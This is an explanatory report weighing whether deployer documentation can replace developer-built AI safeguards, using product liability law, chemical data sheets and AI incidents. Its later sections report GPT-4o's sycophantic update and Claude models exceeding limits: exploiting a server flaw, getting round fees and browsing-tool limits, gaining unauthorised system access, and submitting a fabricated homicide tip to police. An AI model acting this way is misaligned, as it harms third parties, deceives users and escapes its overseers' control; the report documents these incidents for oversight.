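# Whether documentation for deployers can replace safeguards built in by AI developers

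## The claim, the actors and the documents

Documentation for deployers is the information that an AI developer gives to organisations that build products on its model or use those products. It ranges from a few pages on a model's tests and limits to long technical files, and often comes with tools for monitoring and adjusting the product. Organisations depend on it because most of those that use AI did not train the model and cannot inspect it. A general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task without separate training for each, may be used in a hiring tool, a tutoring app and a bank's help desk at the same time. The bank knows its customers well but knows very little about the model. Developers build protections into a model before others use it, but some writers on AI policy hold that deployers could manage the risks themselves if they had good enough information.

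### Three organisations and one product

Suppose a firm writes a program that summarises doctors' notes so that the next doctor on shift can quickly learn a patient's history. The program sends the notes to a general-purpose model made by a large AI company, and the firm sells the finished product to a hospital. The AI company is the developer, which trains and releases the model. The firm is the integrator, which builds a product on someone else's model, and the hospital is the deployer, which uses the product.

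| | Sees | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training data, the test results and the model's internals; the incoming requests, if it runs the model on its own servers | The model, its filters, and who has access |
| Integrator | Its own software, the instructions it gives the model and the answers that come back | The instructions, the surrounding software and the choice of model; sometimes the model too, through further training |
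| Hospital | The notes, the patients, the staff, and what happens after a bad summary | The product's settings, who uses it and for what, who checks the summaries, and whether to stop |

Sources use different terms for these roles. In the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, the developer is the "provider" of the model and the integrator is a "downstream provider". Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, use "deployer" for anyone who puts a model into an application, including the integrator. The lawyer Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, adds the fine-tuner, who trains an existing model further on specialised data. One organisation can hold several of these roles. For example, a hospital with its own programmers might be both integrator and deployer.

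How much the integrator can see depends on how the developer releases the model. Many developers keep the model on their own servers and let customers use it only through an API, an interface that takes in text and sends back text. Others publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can download, inspect and alter. The developer cannot then correct or recall the downloaded copies.

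### What the developer hands down and what it keeps

The best-known document is the model card, a developer's own report on its model, in a format that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. According to Teichmann, a card covers the model's design, training data, intended uses, known failures and test scores, including scores for separate groups of people. A system card is the longer form that companies publish with frontier models, the most capable of their time. Training documentation records how the developer gathered its data and how it trained and tested the model. The integrator then writes instructions for use, which explain to the hospital what the product is for, how well it performs and where a person should check it. Some suppliers add a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components that could show the hospital which model and version its summariser runs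 on. EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to give integrators much of this information.

The documents come with oversight tools, including logs of what the product did, monitoring panels, settings, filters and procedures for human review. If a summary goes wrong, the hospital can send the log back to the integrator. The hospital can also run a local evaluation by testing the product on its own notes, and a good model card would help it decide what to look for.

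Upstream safeguards are measures that the developer builds in or keeps under its control. In safety training, the developer adjusts the model until it declines certain requests or makes certain errors less often. Output filters are separate programs that check what the model produces and block some of it. Access limits restrict who may use the model, through which interface and for what purposes. The most drastic safeguard is to withhold a model from release or withdraw it afterwards. Whether a measure is an upstream safeguard depends on who controls it, so a filter that the developer runs for every customer is one, while a similar filter that the hospital can switch off is an oversight tool.

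### The claim and its six conditions

The strong form of the claim is that documentation can replace a safeguard, meaning that an organisation with the documents and oversight tools can keep a given risk as low as the developer's safeguard would have kept it. The weak form is only that documentation reduces some risk. People who defend the weak form sometimes write as if they had established the strong one, so this report distinguishes the two by how much risk remains.

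Suppose the summariser sometimes drops a negation, turning "no sign of a fracture" into "sign of a fracture". Let R₀ be the rate at which such errors reach a doctor when the hospital has neither safeguard nor documentation, R_S the rate with the safeguard alone, R_D the rate with documentation alone, and R_SD the rate with both. Documentation is a substitute for the safeguard if R_D ≤ R_S. It is a complement if it lowers the rate only when combined with the safeguard, so that R_SD < R_S but R_D ≥ R₀.

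Some invented figures show the difference between the weak and strong forms of the claim. Suppose that 40 summaries in 10,000 mislead a doctor in this way without any intervention, and that extra training by the developer cuts the number to 10. If a warning in the model card leads the hospital to check summaries, and the checks alone also cut the number to 10, the warning is a substitute for the training. If the checks cut it only to 25, the weak form is true and the strong form is false, and a hospital that replaced the safeguard with the warning would have 15 more misleading summaries in every 10,000. The answer may differ between risks, even within one product.

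For the warning to do the safeguard's work, six things have to hold.

1. Known: the developer, or the integrator, has found out that the model drops negations.
2. Written down: it records the flaw precisely enough to be of use, with some idea of how often it occurs and in what kind of text.
3. Delivered: the record travels from the developer to the integrator and on to the hospital, and it matches the version that the hospital runs.
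4. Understood: the people who choose and run the product at the hospital grasp what the flaw means for their own notes.
5. Controllable: the hospital has some means, such as a setting or a second reader, that can lower the risk as far as the safeguard would have.
6. Acted on: the hospital uses those means, and goes on using them when the wards are busy.

The strong claim depends on all of these premises for each risk. If the hospital discovers the dropped negations through its own testing, the patients are better off, but not because of the developer's documentation. The safeguard depends much less on the hospital, because a model that rarely drops a negation is safer even on a ward where nobody has opened the manual.

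### The case for the claim

The best-supported argument is that only the deployer knows the context. Teichmann points out that a hospital can validate a tool on its own patients' data, which the model's developer cannot do for every customer. The hospital can also foresee that its doctors will rely too heavily on the tool, and train them accordingly. Raman and colleagues make the same point about fairness, which they argue arises from how people use a model and is not a fixed property of the model. One of their examples is speech recognition, which makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer can measure that error rate in a laboratory, but if a court adopts a faulty transcript as its official record, the error can affect a judgment, and only someone who can observe the courtroom can catch it.

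Developers also cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such models with systems built for one task, such as scoring loan applications. Evaluators know what a loan scorer is supposed to do and can compare its predictions with known outcomes, but a general-purpose model has no single task to test against. People use the same model to write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce code, and each use brings its own risks. Developers therefore test broad capabilities, but Wang and colleagues find the link between those scores and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous". A commentary in Fortune (2026) adds that nobody can test in advance what a model will do with a tool that does not yet exist.

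This argument supports the claim less than it seems to. A developer that cannot foresee a use cannot describe its risks either, so its model card will have the same gap as its safeguards. The argument does favour testing by the people who run the product, such as the continuous evaluation in real use proposed in Fortune.

Built-in safeguards can also hinder harmless uses. Raman and colleagues describe a model that its developer has "de-biased" so that it will not produce racist language. Such a model may be useless for finding clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning or occupying a home, because the task requires handling that language. A filter against talk of suicide could cause the same problem for a hospital by cutting passages out of psychiatric notes. This objection is serious, but it leaves open whether documentation would keep the risk as low.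 A regulator might reasonably accept 25 misleading summaries instead of 10 to keep a model useful elsewhere. That would trade more risk for usefulness, and the strong claim is that no such trade is necessary.

Much of the political support for moving responsibility downstream comes from people who want the law to govern uses of AI rather than models. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the investment firm a16z, compares a model to a hammer, because the law punishes people who hurt others with hammers but does not dictate how to make them. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would leave AI applications to existing regulators in each sector, and would bar states from regulating AI development or penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct. The industry analyst Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate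 Over Frontier AI Regulation*, would apply existing law sector by sector by default. AZB & Partners (2025), an Indian law firm, reads India's national guidelines as an attempt to govern applications more than the underlying technology. Wang and colleagues make a similar recommendation on scholarly grounds, arguing that the only features all uses of a model share are technical ones, such as the computing power used to train it, and that these are poor proxies for harm.

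These positions concern whom the law should address, and someone could accept them all and still doubt that documentation replaces safeguards. Perault's case rests on enforcing the law against wrongdoers, not on documentation. His hammer comparison also suits a fraudster better than a hospital, which means no harm and may not know that its summariser drops negations. Holding the hospital responsible gives it a reason to prevent the error, but not the knowledge or the means. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) also note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that regulating uses can be just as onerous, since the cost of compliance deters organisations from adopting AI at all. They would aim the rules for frontier AI at the large companies that develop it.

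Engler (2022) does state the strong form of the claim outright. *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* proposes that developers who want their models used in hiring, medicine, education or finance should have to hand over the model itself, along with documentation of its data and training. This is much more than a model card provides. Firms that receive both, he argues, "can fully bear responsibility" for what follows. He considers API access inadequate because it limits how far a customer can probe or alter the model, and because charges that rise with the amount of data discourage extensive testing. His argument concerns integrators, which have engineers, and does not extend to a hospital that buys a finished product. Making a firm fully responsible for errors also does not guarantee fewer of them.

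Others would divide the duties. Teichmann proposes four tests: who controls the relevant part of the system, who can foresee the harm, who benefits, and who has the capability to act. In the hospital's case, these tests would make the developer responsible for the model's broad hazards, such as sometimes repeating personal data from its training set, which the developer can detect and reduce far better than any customer. The integrator would validate the model for medical notes, and the hospital would monitor the summaries, train its staff and stop using the product if it proved unsafe. Raman and colleagues give the developer somewhat less responsibility for fairness, arguing that researchers do not yet understand well how training choices affect finished products. They still expect developers to study that link and to disclose whom they supply, and they warn that disclosure is "no guarantee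 of accountability". The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) likewise list obligations in proportion to each party's function, risk and diligence. In all these schemes, documentation connects parties that each do part of the work, so it is closer to a complement to built-in safeguards than a substitute for them.

Dividing responsibility is also difficult, because the parties' contributions can be hard to separate. If a doctor asks the summariser for "just the essentials" and it leaves out an allergy, both the design and the request have contributed. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, raises this problem against the White House proposal, which assumes a clear line between a developer's design and a third party's conduct.

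Every version of the case also assumes a deployer who wants to prevent the harm, but for some harms no such deployer exists. Engler concedes that his plan does nothing about people who use models to make non-consensual pornography or disinformation, and probably makes such misuse slightly worse by spreading the models more widely. The Substack writer oliritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues that only developers can mitigate some other harms, including models that help someone hack a bank or make a biological weapon, and models that escape human control. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) makes a similar distinction between frontier models and other widely deployed AI. For AI below the frontier, the company would rely mainly on existing law, amended where necessary. Developers of frontier models would have to attest, before each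 major release, that they had followed their published safety framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and mitigation.

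## When a warning may stand in for a safer design

Makers of machines, drugs and chemicals had to choose between built-in safeguards and written warnings long before AI developers did, and engineers and courts have worked out rules for choosing. In general, a maker must first make the product as safe as it reasonably can, and may rely on warnings only for the risk that remains. American courts make some exceptions for companies that sell through an expert middleman. These exceptions are the closest thing in law to letting an AI developer pass a risk to its customers by documenting it.

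### Design first, information last

Machine designers follow three steps, which the sensor maker Keyence sets out in *3-step Method*. They look for an inherently safe design, then add guards and other protective devices, and only then give the user information. For a press that could crush a hand, they might begin by narrowing the opening until no hand fits. If the press needs a wide opening to do its job, they add a guard that stops the machine when someone lifts it. A sign and a manual warn the user about any remaining danger.

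The order of priority comes from ISO 12100, the machine safety standard of the International Organization for Standardization. In an earlier edition, ISO (2003) explained that protection inherent in the machine is likely to keep working, whereas guards may fail or be bypassed, and "information for use may not be followed". The automation company Pilz notes in *Principles for the safe design of machinery* that the EU's Machinery Directive makes this order a legal duty. The duty can also fall on a machine's operator, because a factory that links several machines together, or substantially modifies one, takes on the obligations of a manufacturer. A hospital that builds its own summariser on a general-purpose model is in a similar position.

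The AI Act applies the same order to software. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider of a high-risk AI system must eliminate or reduce the risks it has identified "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development". For risks it cannot eliminate, it must add mitigation and control measures where appropriate. Finally, it must give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The provider must meet all three duties, so it cannot replace the design work with better instructions. It must also judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. In doing so, it must consider how much technical knowledge and experience it can expect of the deployer, so instructions suited to a bank's data scientists may be inadequate for a small clinic.

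Article 9 binds the provider of the finished system, which is often the integrator. The developer of the underlying model has this duty only if it also supplies the system. In the summariser's case, perhaps only the developer can do the extra training that would stop the model from dropping negations. The integrator could choose another model or add software that compares each summary with the notes, but it controls only part of the design that the law requires it to fix first.

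The article also covers fewer products than its wording might suggest. High-risk systems fall into two groups:

- Stand-alone systems in sensitive fields, among them employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A program that ranks job applicants is an example.
- AI embedded in products that already come under EU product safety law, such as medical devices. The summariser might qualify as a medical device, but a tool that merely condenses notes could fall outside the article altogether.

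Neither group has to comply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The law firm Cuatrecasas gives the new dates in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products.

### Why a clear warning does not excuse a poor design

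American law reaches a similar result through lawsuits. The most influential summary of the law on this subject is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts may choose whether to follow it. Section 2 treats a design as defective when a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and its omission leaves the product "not reasonably safe". Comment l to that section addresses makers who rely on a warning instead of a safer design.

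An older rule was more favorable to sellers. Under comment j of the 1965 Restatement (Second) of Torts, a seller could assume that users would read and heed a warning, and a product that was safe if they did so was not defective. This was a legal version of the strong claim that documentation can replace built-in safeguards.

The Texas Supreme Court applied that rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez was mounting a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim when it burst and injured him. A red and yellow label on the tyre warned against using a rim of that size, with a picture of a worker thrown into the air, and Martinez did not dispute that the warning was adequate. He argued that Goodrich should have used a stronger bead, the wire-reinforced edge that holds a tyre to its rim. Several competitors had adopted such a bead by the early 1980s, and Goodrich did so in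 1991, a year after it made his tyre. The jury found the tyre defective, and the court upheld that finding.

The judges refused to follow comment j and relied on comment l, whose drafters wrote that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". They explained that a warning may not reach users, and that users may be inattentive or not motivated enough to follow it. In terms of the six conditions, these are failures of delivery, understanding and action. Martinez's case adds a failure of control. The label was accurate, but he lacked equipment and knowledge that he needed to follow it. His employer had not given him a working tyre-mounting machine, and there was no evidence that he had the other safety equipment mentioned on the label. He also believed that the sizes matched, because he had just taken a 16-inch tyre off the same rim.

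Under comment l, an adequate warning will still normally make a product reasonably safe where no safer design is reasonably possible. The Texas Supreme Court also said that a product is not defective merely because it could be safer. An injured person has to show that the benefits of the alternative design foreseeably outweigh its costs, including any loss of usefulness, and the jury may count a good warning in the maker's favour. The dissenting judges pointed out that few accidents had been reported with tyres that carried this label, which is some evidence that the label worked for most people.

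Suppose a court treated the summariser as a product. In the earlier example, the developer's extra training left 10 misleading summaries in 10,000, and checks prompted by a warning left 25. If the training was affordable and kept the summaries just as useful, the warning would probably not protect the developer from liability. If the training made the model so cautious that doctors stopped using it, a jury could accept the warning despite the extra errors.

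### Doctors as middlemen

Many products reach the people they might harm through someone who knows more than they do. Drugs are the standard example. Few patients can weigh a list of side effects against their own illness, but a doctor can. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device therefore meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor. The doctrine has three main conditions:

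1. The product reaches the patient through a doctor or another health professional who decides on its use.
2. The maker gives that professional an adequate warning.
3. The professional is in a position to reduce the risk. Under section 6 of the Restatement, a maker that has reason to know otherwise must warn the patient directly.

The hospital's doctors have the right training and are responsible for the patient. But they did not select the summariser for a particular patient as they would a drug, and the third condition is the hardest for them to meet. A doctor who is warned that a drug is dangerous for people with kidney disease knows which patients should not have it. If the warning is that the summariser sometimes drops a negation, the doctor would have to read the original notes to find out which summaries are wrong, and the hospital bought the product to save that time. The doctrine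 would fit better if the product displayed the source sentence beside each finding, because a doctor could then check the important ones in seconds.

### Other expert buyers

The sophisticated intermediary doctrine extends the idea beyond medicine to any knowledgeable buyer that passes a product on. The Supreme Court of California adopted it in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016). In the 1970s Special Electric brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, the largest American manufacturer of asbestos products. William Webb, a warehouse worker and driver, handled cement pipe that contained traces of it and bore no warning. In 2011 doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. The jury assigned 49% of the fault to Johns-Manville, 18% to Special Electric and 33% to others. Special Electric argued that it had no duty to warn a company that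 knew so much about asbestos.

Under the court's rule, a supplier may discharge its duty to warn end users if two things are true:

1. It adequately warned its immediate buyer, or it sold to a sophisticated buyer that it knew was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger.
2. It actually and reasonably relied on that buyer to warn the people downstream.

Whether the reliance was reasonable depends mainly on how grave the risk is, how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, and whether the supplier could have warned the users directly. The supplier has to prove all of this, and Special Electric did not. Johns-Manville knew that asbestos was dangerous, but no evidence established that it knew of the particular danger of crocidolite, and at least one Special Electric salesperson had told customers that crocidolite was safer than other kinds. Special Electric also had not tried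 to show that it relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone.

An earlier California decision, *Persons v. Salomon North America*, applied the doctrine in a manufacturer's favour. A maker of ski bindings knew that its bindings might not release properly from certain untreated plastic boots, and it told a rental shop how to recognise and treat them. When a skier was hurt, the appeal court held that the maker had done enough, because it had no effective way to warn each skier and the shop had its own legal duty to its customers. The maker had also given the shop a specific flaw to look for and a remedy that its staff could apply, which few warnings about AI models do.

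The table below applies the *Webb* conditions to both sales in the summariser's supply chain, assuming the integrator is a firm of a dozen people.

| Condition | Developer relies on the small integrator | Integrator relies on the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer has an adequate warning or should know of the specific danger | Met if the model card describes dropped negations; a general awareness that language models make mistakes is probably too little | Met if the instructions describe the flaw; a hospital without AI specialists could hardly know of it otherwise |
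| Gravity of the risk | High if the developer knows of the medical use, so it may have to ask how the firm warns its customers | High, and the integrator knows it |
| Buyer is likely to pass the warning on | Doubtful, because a small firm may not see what the flaw means for medical notes and may fear losing sales | More likely, because the hospital has duties to its patients and can brief its doctors |
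| Supplier could warn users directly | Hard if the firm downloaded the weights; possible in part through an API, though the integrator decides what doctors see | Easy, since the integrator can put a notice on the screen |
| Supplier actually relied on the buyer | Needs evidence, such as a contract term or correspondence about warnings | Needs the same kind of evidence |

The hospital is a more reliable intermediary than the integrator, but the integrator has less excuse than the developer for leaving the warning to its buyer. The Supreme Court of California, in discussing reliability, mentioned that a manufacturer may withhold information about a component if a warning would make its own product less attractive.

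Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye agreed with the outcome in *Webb* but thought the first condition too lenient, because it lets a supplier stay silent when its buyer should know of the danger but may not. She argued that warning a direct buyer costs almost nothing, and that if every company in a chain may assume the next one knows, none of them has to give a warning. That could easily happen with AI products, where a developer might assume that firms building on its model understand its weaknesses, and those firms might assume the same of their customers.

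The doctrine is also a defence only to claims about missing warnings. The jury in *Webb* had found no design defect, and the court expressed no view on liability for one. A developer that had warned everybody perfectly could still face the argument that a safer model was available, just as Goodrich faced the argument that a safer tyre was available.

Developers might get more help from the component parts rule, which the Supreme Court of California also described. A seller of a part is not liable for the finished product unless the part itself was defective and caused the injury, or the seller participated in a faulty integration. Sellers also need not warn a sophisticated buyer about dangers that arise because the part does not suit the buyer's special purpose. If a model summarises ordinary prose well and fails only on the shorthand in medical notes, the developer could argue that the integrator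 chose the wrong part. If the model drops negations in every kind of text, the fault lies in the part. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *California Adopts the Sophisticated Intermediary Doctrine* (2016), expected that the *Webb* rule itself could apply to many types of component suppliers, though no court in these cases considered software.

### The EU's new liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its instructions and labelling along with its design. According to the directive's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles,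 warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

The maker of a defective component can be liable together with the maker of the finished product. A patient injured because of a bad summary could therefore claim against the integrator and, if the model itself was defective, probably against the developer too. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the design of the integrator's product. Neither company can exclude its liability to the patient by contract. A mistake by the hospital does not reduce what the companies owe the patient, although they may be able to recover some of it from the hospital under national law. So a developer cannot escape a claim by showing that the hospital ignored the model card.

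### What happened with chemical safety data sheets

Chemical suppliers have given their customers safety documents for decades, and the strengths and weaknesses of this practice are unusually well documented. A safety data sheet lists a product's hazardous ingredients, their health effects, first aid measures and protective equipment. Under the hazard communication rule that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted in 1983, manufacturers must assess the hazards of their chemicals and pass the results to customers on labels and data sheets. Employers must give workers access to both and train them.

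OSHA's *Hazard Communication in the 21st Century Workplace* (2004) described how many employers compared safety data sheets before buying and chose the less hazardous product, and also used the sheets to select gloves and respirators. But studies that OSHA collected found that the sheets were often inaccurate. In one that it commissioned in 1991, a physician and a toxicologist checked 150 sheets against standard reference works. They found accurate information about health effects on 37% of the sheets, correct first aid on 76%, the right protective equipment on 47% and all the relevant exposure limits on 47%. Only 11% were accurate in all four areas. That is more than the 6% or so expected if the errors had been independent, so some suppliers were probably more careful than others throughout. The reviewers judged only 10% of the sheets inaccurate overall, since many had a mixture of accurate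 and partly accurate information.

A companion study gave 91 workers four data sheets each and let them consult the sheets while being tested. On average they understood about two-thirds of the health and safety information. They did best with direct instructions, such as how to give first aid, and struggled with technical descriptions of harm to particular organs and with the difference between acute and chronic effects. Eighteen of them also tried a short card of standard phrases, and their average scores were 6% to 23% higher. OSHA doubted that one document could serve workers, safety professionals and fire crews equally well. Model cards have a similarly mixed readership of engineers, buyers and regulators.

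Some of the accidents OSHA recounted involved people who followed the safety data sheet. A university researcher wore latex gloves, as the sheet for dimethylmercury advised, and died ten months after a few drops fell on a glove. Later tests showed that the chemical passes through latex almost instantly. At a plant in Lodi, New Jersey, where an explosion killed five workers, the sheets for two chemicals in the same blender gave opposite advice about using water on a fire. In these cases the documents were wrong, and readers had no easy way to tell. At a paper mill in Alabama, by contrast, the manufacturer's sheet correctly warned that sodium hydrosulfide gives off a toxic gas on contact with acid. But the company had not required detailed training about the gas for workers in that part of the mill, and two contractors died.

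OSHA cautioned that its studies were small and in some cases old, and that nobody had carried out a comprehensive survey. *Accuracy, comprehensibility, and use of material safety data sheets* (Nicol et al., 2008) is a more systematic review, covering 24 articles selected from 280 found in the scientific literature. Most of the studies that examined accuracy found sheets that omitted some of the chemicals present, including known carcinogens and substances that cause serious allergies. Workers struggled to understand sheets with complex language or bad layouts, and workplaces underused them. The studies did not compare injuries in workplaces with and without data sheets, so they cannot show how much harm the sheets prevent.

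More recent inspections suggest that suppliers find it easier to provide data sheets than to get them right. In 2023 inspectors in 28 European countries checked over 2,500 sheets for the European Chemicals Agency. The trade site Textination republished the results in *ECHA* (2024). Suppliers had provided the sheet when required in 96% of cases, but 35% of the sheets did not comply with the law, and 27% had poor-quality data, such as wrong information about hazards or ingredients. The agency reported an improvement on earlier projects. In one of those, according to ECHA's *preliminary results of enforcement project point to high rates of incompliance*, 52% of companies had non-compliant sheets, though a share of companies is not directly comparable with a share of sheets.

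Better data has also made the documents harder to use. According to *Risk communication for protection against hazardous substances in the workplace*, a German review, the EU's chemicals regulation gave data sheets a firmer factual basis but made them considerably longer. The review recommends that suppliers cut them back to the essentials.

Suppliers of nanomaterials often reuse the data sheet for the ordinary form of the substance, although very small particles can behave differently. *NanoSafe III* cites an assessment of 67 nanomaterial data sheets that rated 36% unreliable and another 36% only partly reliable. An integrator that further trains a model but passes on the original model card would be making the same mistake as suppliers who reuse a data sheet.

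The other problem concerns exposure scenarios, the attachments that describe how to use a chemical safely. *Comparison between Communicated and Calculated Exposure Estimates Obtained through Three Modeling Tools* found that, in the companies it examined, the generic scenarios often did not match how the customer used the substance. The sheets also sometimes described working conditions that differed from those observed on site. When a scenario did not match, the customer had to recalculate the safe conditions or change its process, and many customers were small firms without the staff or experience to do so. Similarly, a small integrator that receives general test scores for a model has to do its own testing to learn how the model handles medical notes.

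Inspections like those of 2023 also reveal little about what employers do with the documents. Warmington (2025) reports in *REF-15 will focus on enforcement* that European inspectors plan to check in 2027 whether workplaces properly carry out the protective measures that the sheets recommend.

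## Risks the developer does not know about

The dimethylmercury case showed that a supplier cannot warn customers about a danger it has not discovered. The same is true of an AI developer. What the developer can document depends on whether it knows about a risk, could find the risk by testing, or has tested and missed it.

| Risk | In the summariser | What a document can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The developer has measured dropped negations in 40 of 10,000 summaries | The flaw, its rate and the kind of text in which it occurs |
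| Findable | The developer has never tested the model on medical shorthand | A list of what it did and did not test, so that the hospital knows where to look |
| Missed | The model passes the developer's tests and fails under conditions that those tests do not reproduce | General caution, and a promise to report problems later |

Whether a developer finds a risk depends partly on how much testing it can do. If a flaw occurs in a fraction p of uses and the developer checks n independent cases, the chance that it sees no example is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 40 in 10,000, a developer that tested 1,000 summaries would miss the dropped negations only about 2% of the time. At 1 in 10,000, it would miss them 90% of the time, and it would need to test about 30,000 summaries to reduce that to 5%. Such a rare flaw can still affect many people. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million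 people were using ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025. If each of them had one conversation a week, a 1-in-10,000 flaw would appear 50,000 times a week.

The calculation assumes that the test cases resemble real ones and that somebody is checking for the flaw in question.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The new version flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company described the checks it had made before the release:

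- Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths and coding, "generally looked good", including those that tested behaviour.
- In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions, people seemed to like it.
- Safety evaluations looked mainly for direct harm by malicious users, and also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide.
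- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

No check in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few testers' impressions, and it released the update. It later called this "the wrong call". The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake of the episode was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers.

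OpenAI could have found this risk. It had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged it, but it had not measured sycophancy in this version. A full account of its tests, published on the day of release, would have been accurate and would have reassured readers. OpenAI did admit that its release notes gave too little detail about the changes, but it could hardly have warned of sycophancy in longer notes, since it had no result to report.

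The cause would also have been hard to identify from a description of the training. OpenAI had combined several changes, each of which looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal, a score that steers training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

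OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and monitored how people used the model over the weekend. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A school whose pupils used ChatGPT would have got the older model back without doing anything.

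### Claude on real websites

Developers may also have evidence of a risk for some time before they notice it. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on what its models had done to real websites and servers. It describes four kinds of action: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting round a token or a fee to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web-browsing tool. Anthropic said that the real-world impact was minimal.

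The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which Anthropic had set to invent example tasks for random web pages and then perform them. On 18 July 2026 it reached a Philadelphia police site for tips about unsolved murders and filled in the form. It wrote that it might have information and said it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description of the killer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in anywhere, open accounts, give out personal data, buy things or send destructive content, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

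Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded for investigation. They had not known about it until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) dates that notice to 7 October, 81 days after the tip was submitted. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

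The volume of material is part of the explanation. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company began reviewing its transcripts, the records of what its models did, in July. The company started with cybersecurity tests and looked first for the most serious incidents. It later widened the search to milder cases like the police tip, and was still searching when it published the report.

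Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed a set of runs that had also been connected to the internet by mistake, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident there, dating from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely and found no other case as severe. Anthropic had the transcript of the January incident all along, but no document it wrote before August could have mentioned the incident.

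System cards are also limited because Anthropic publishes them when it releases a model. It released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, nine months before the false tip, and reported then that the model had shown misaligned behaviour less often in its automated tests than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. That comparison may well have been correct, but integrators can learn very little from an average over many scenarios about whether the model will make up a witness statement when given a police form.

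Some of this behaviour is frequent under the right conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, run with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, 20 runs would have a more than 99% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. The difficulty is in setting up the right situation and interpreting the results.

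The October report turned some unknown risks into known ones. Anthropic attributed most of the cases to what it calls persistence, where the model works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. An integrator who reads this has a good reason not to give its product open access to the web. It is harder for the integrator to judge how much the precaution helps because, as Rijo points out, the report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected.

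### Traits that training records do not reveal

Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that when tests miss a trait, the training documentation will sometimes fail to reveal it too. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of cats or owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the student sometimes acquires the trait and gives answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", even though the data never mentions the trait.

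In one of the original experiments, a small OpenAI model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time, and more than 60% of the time after training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured owls. In another version, the teacher gave harmful answers, and models trained on its numbers began to give some too, although the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

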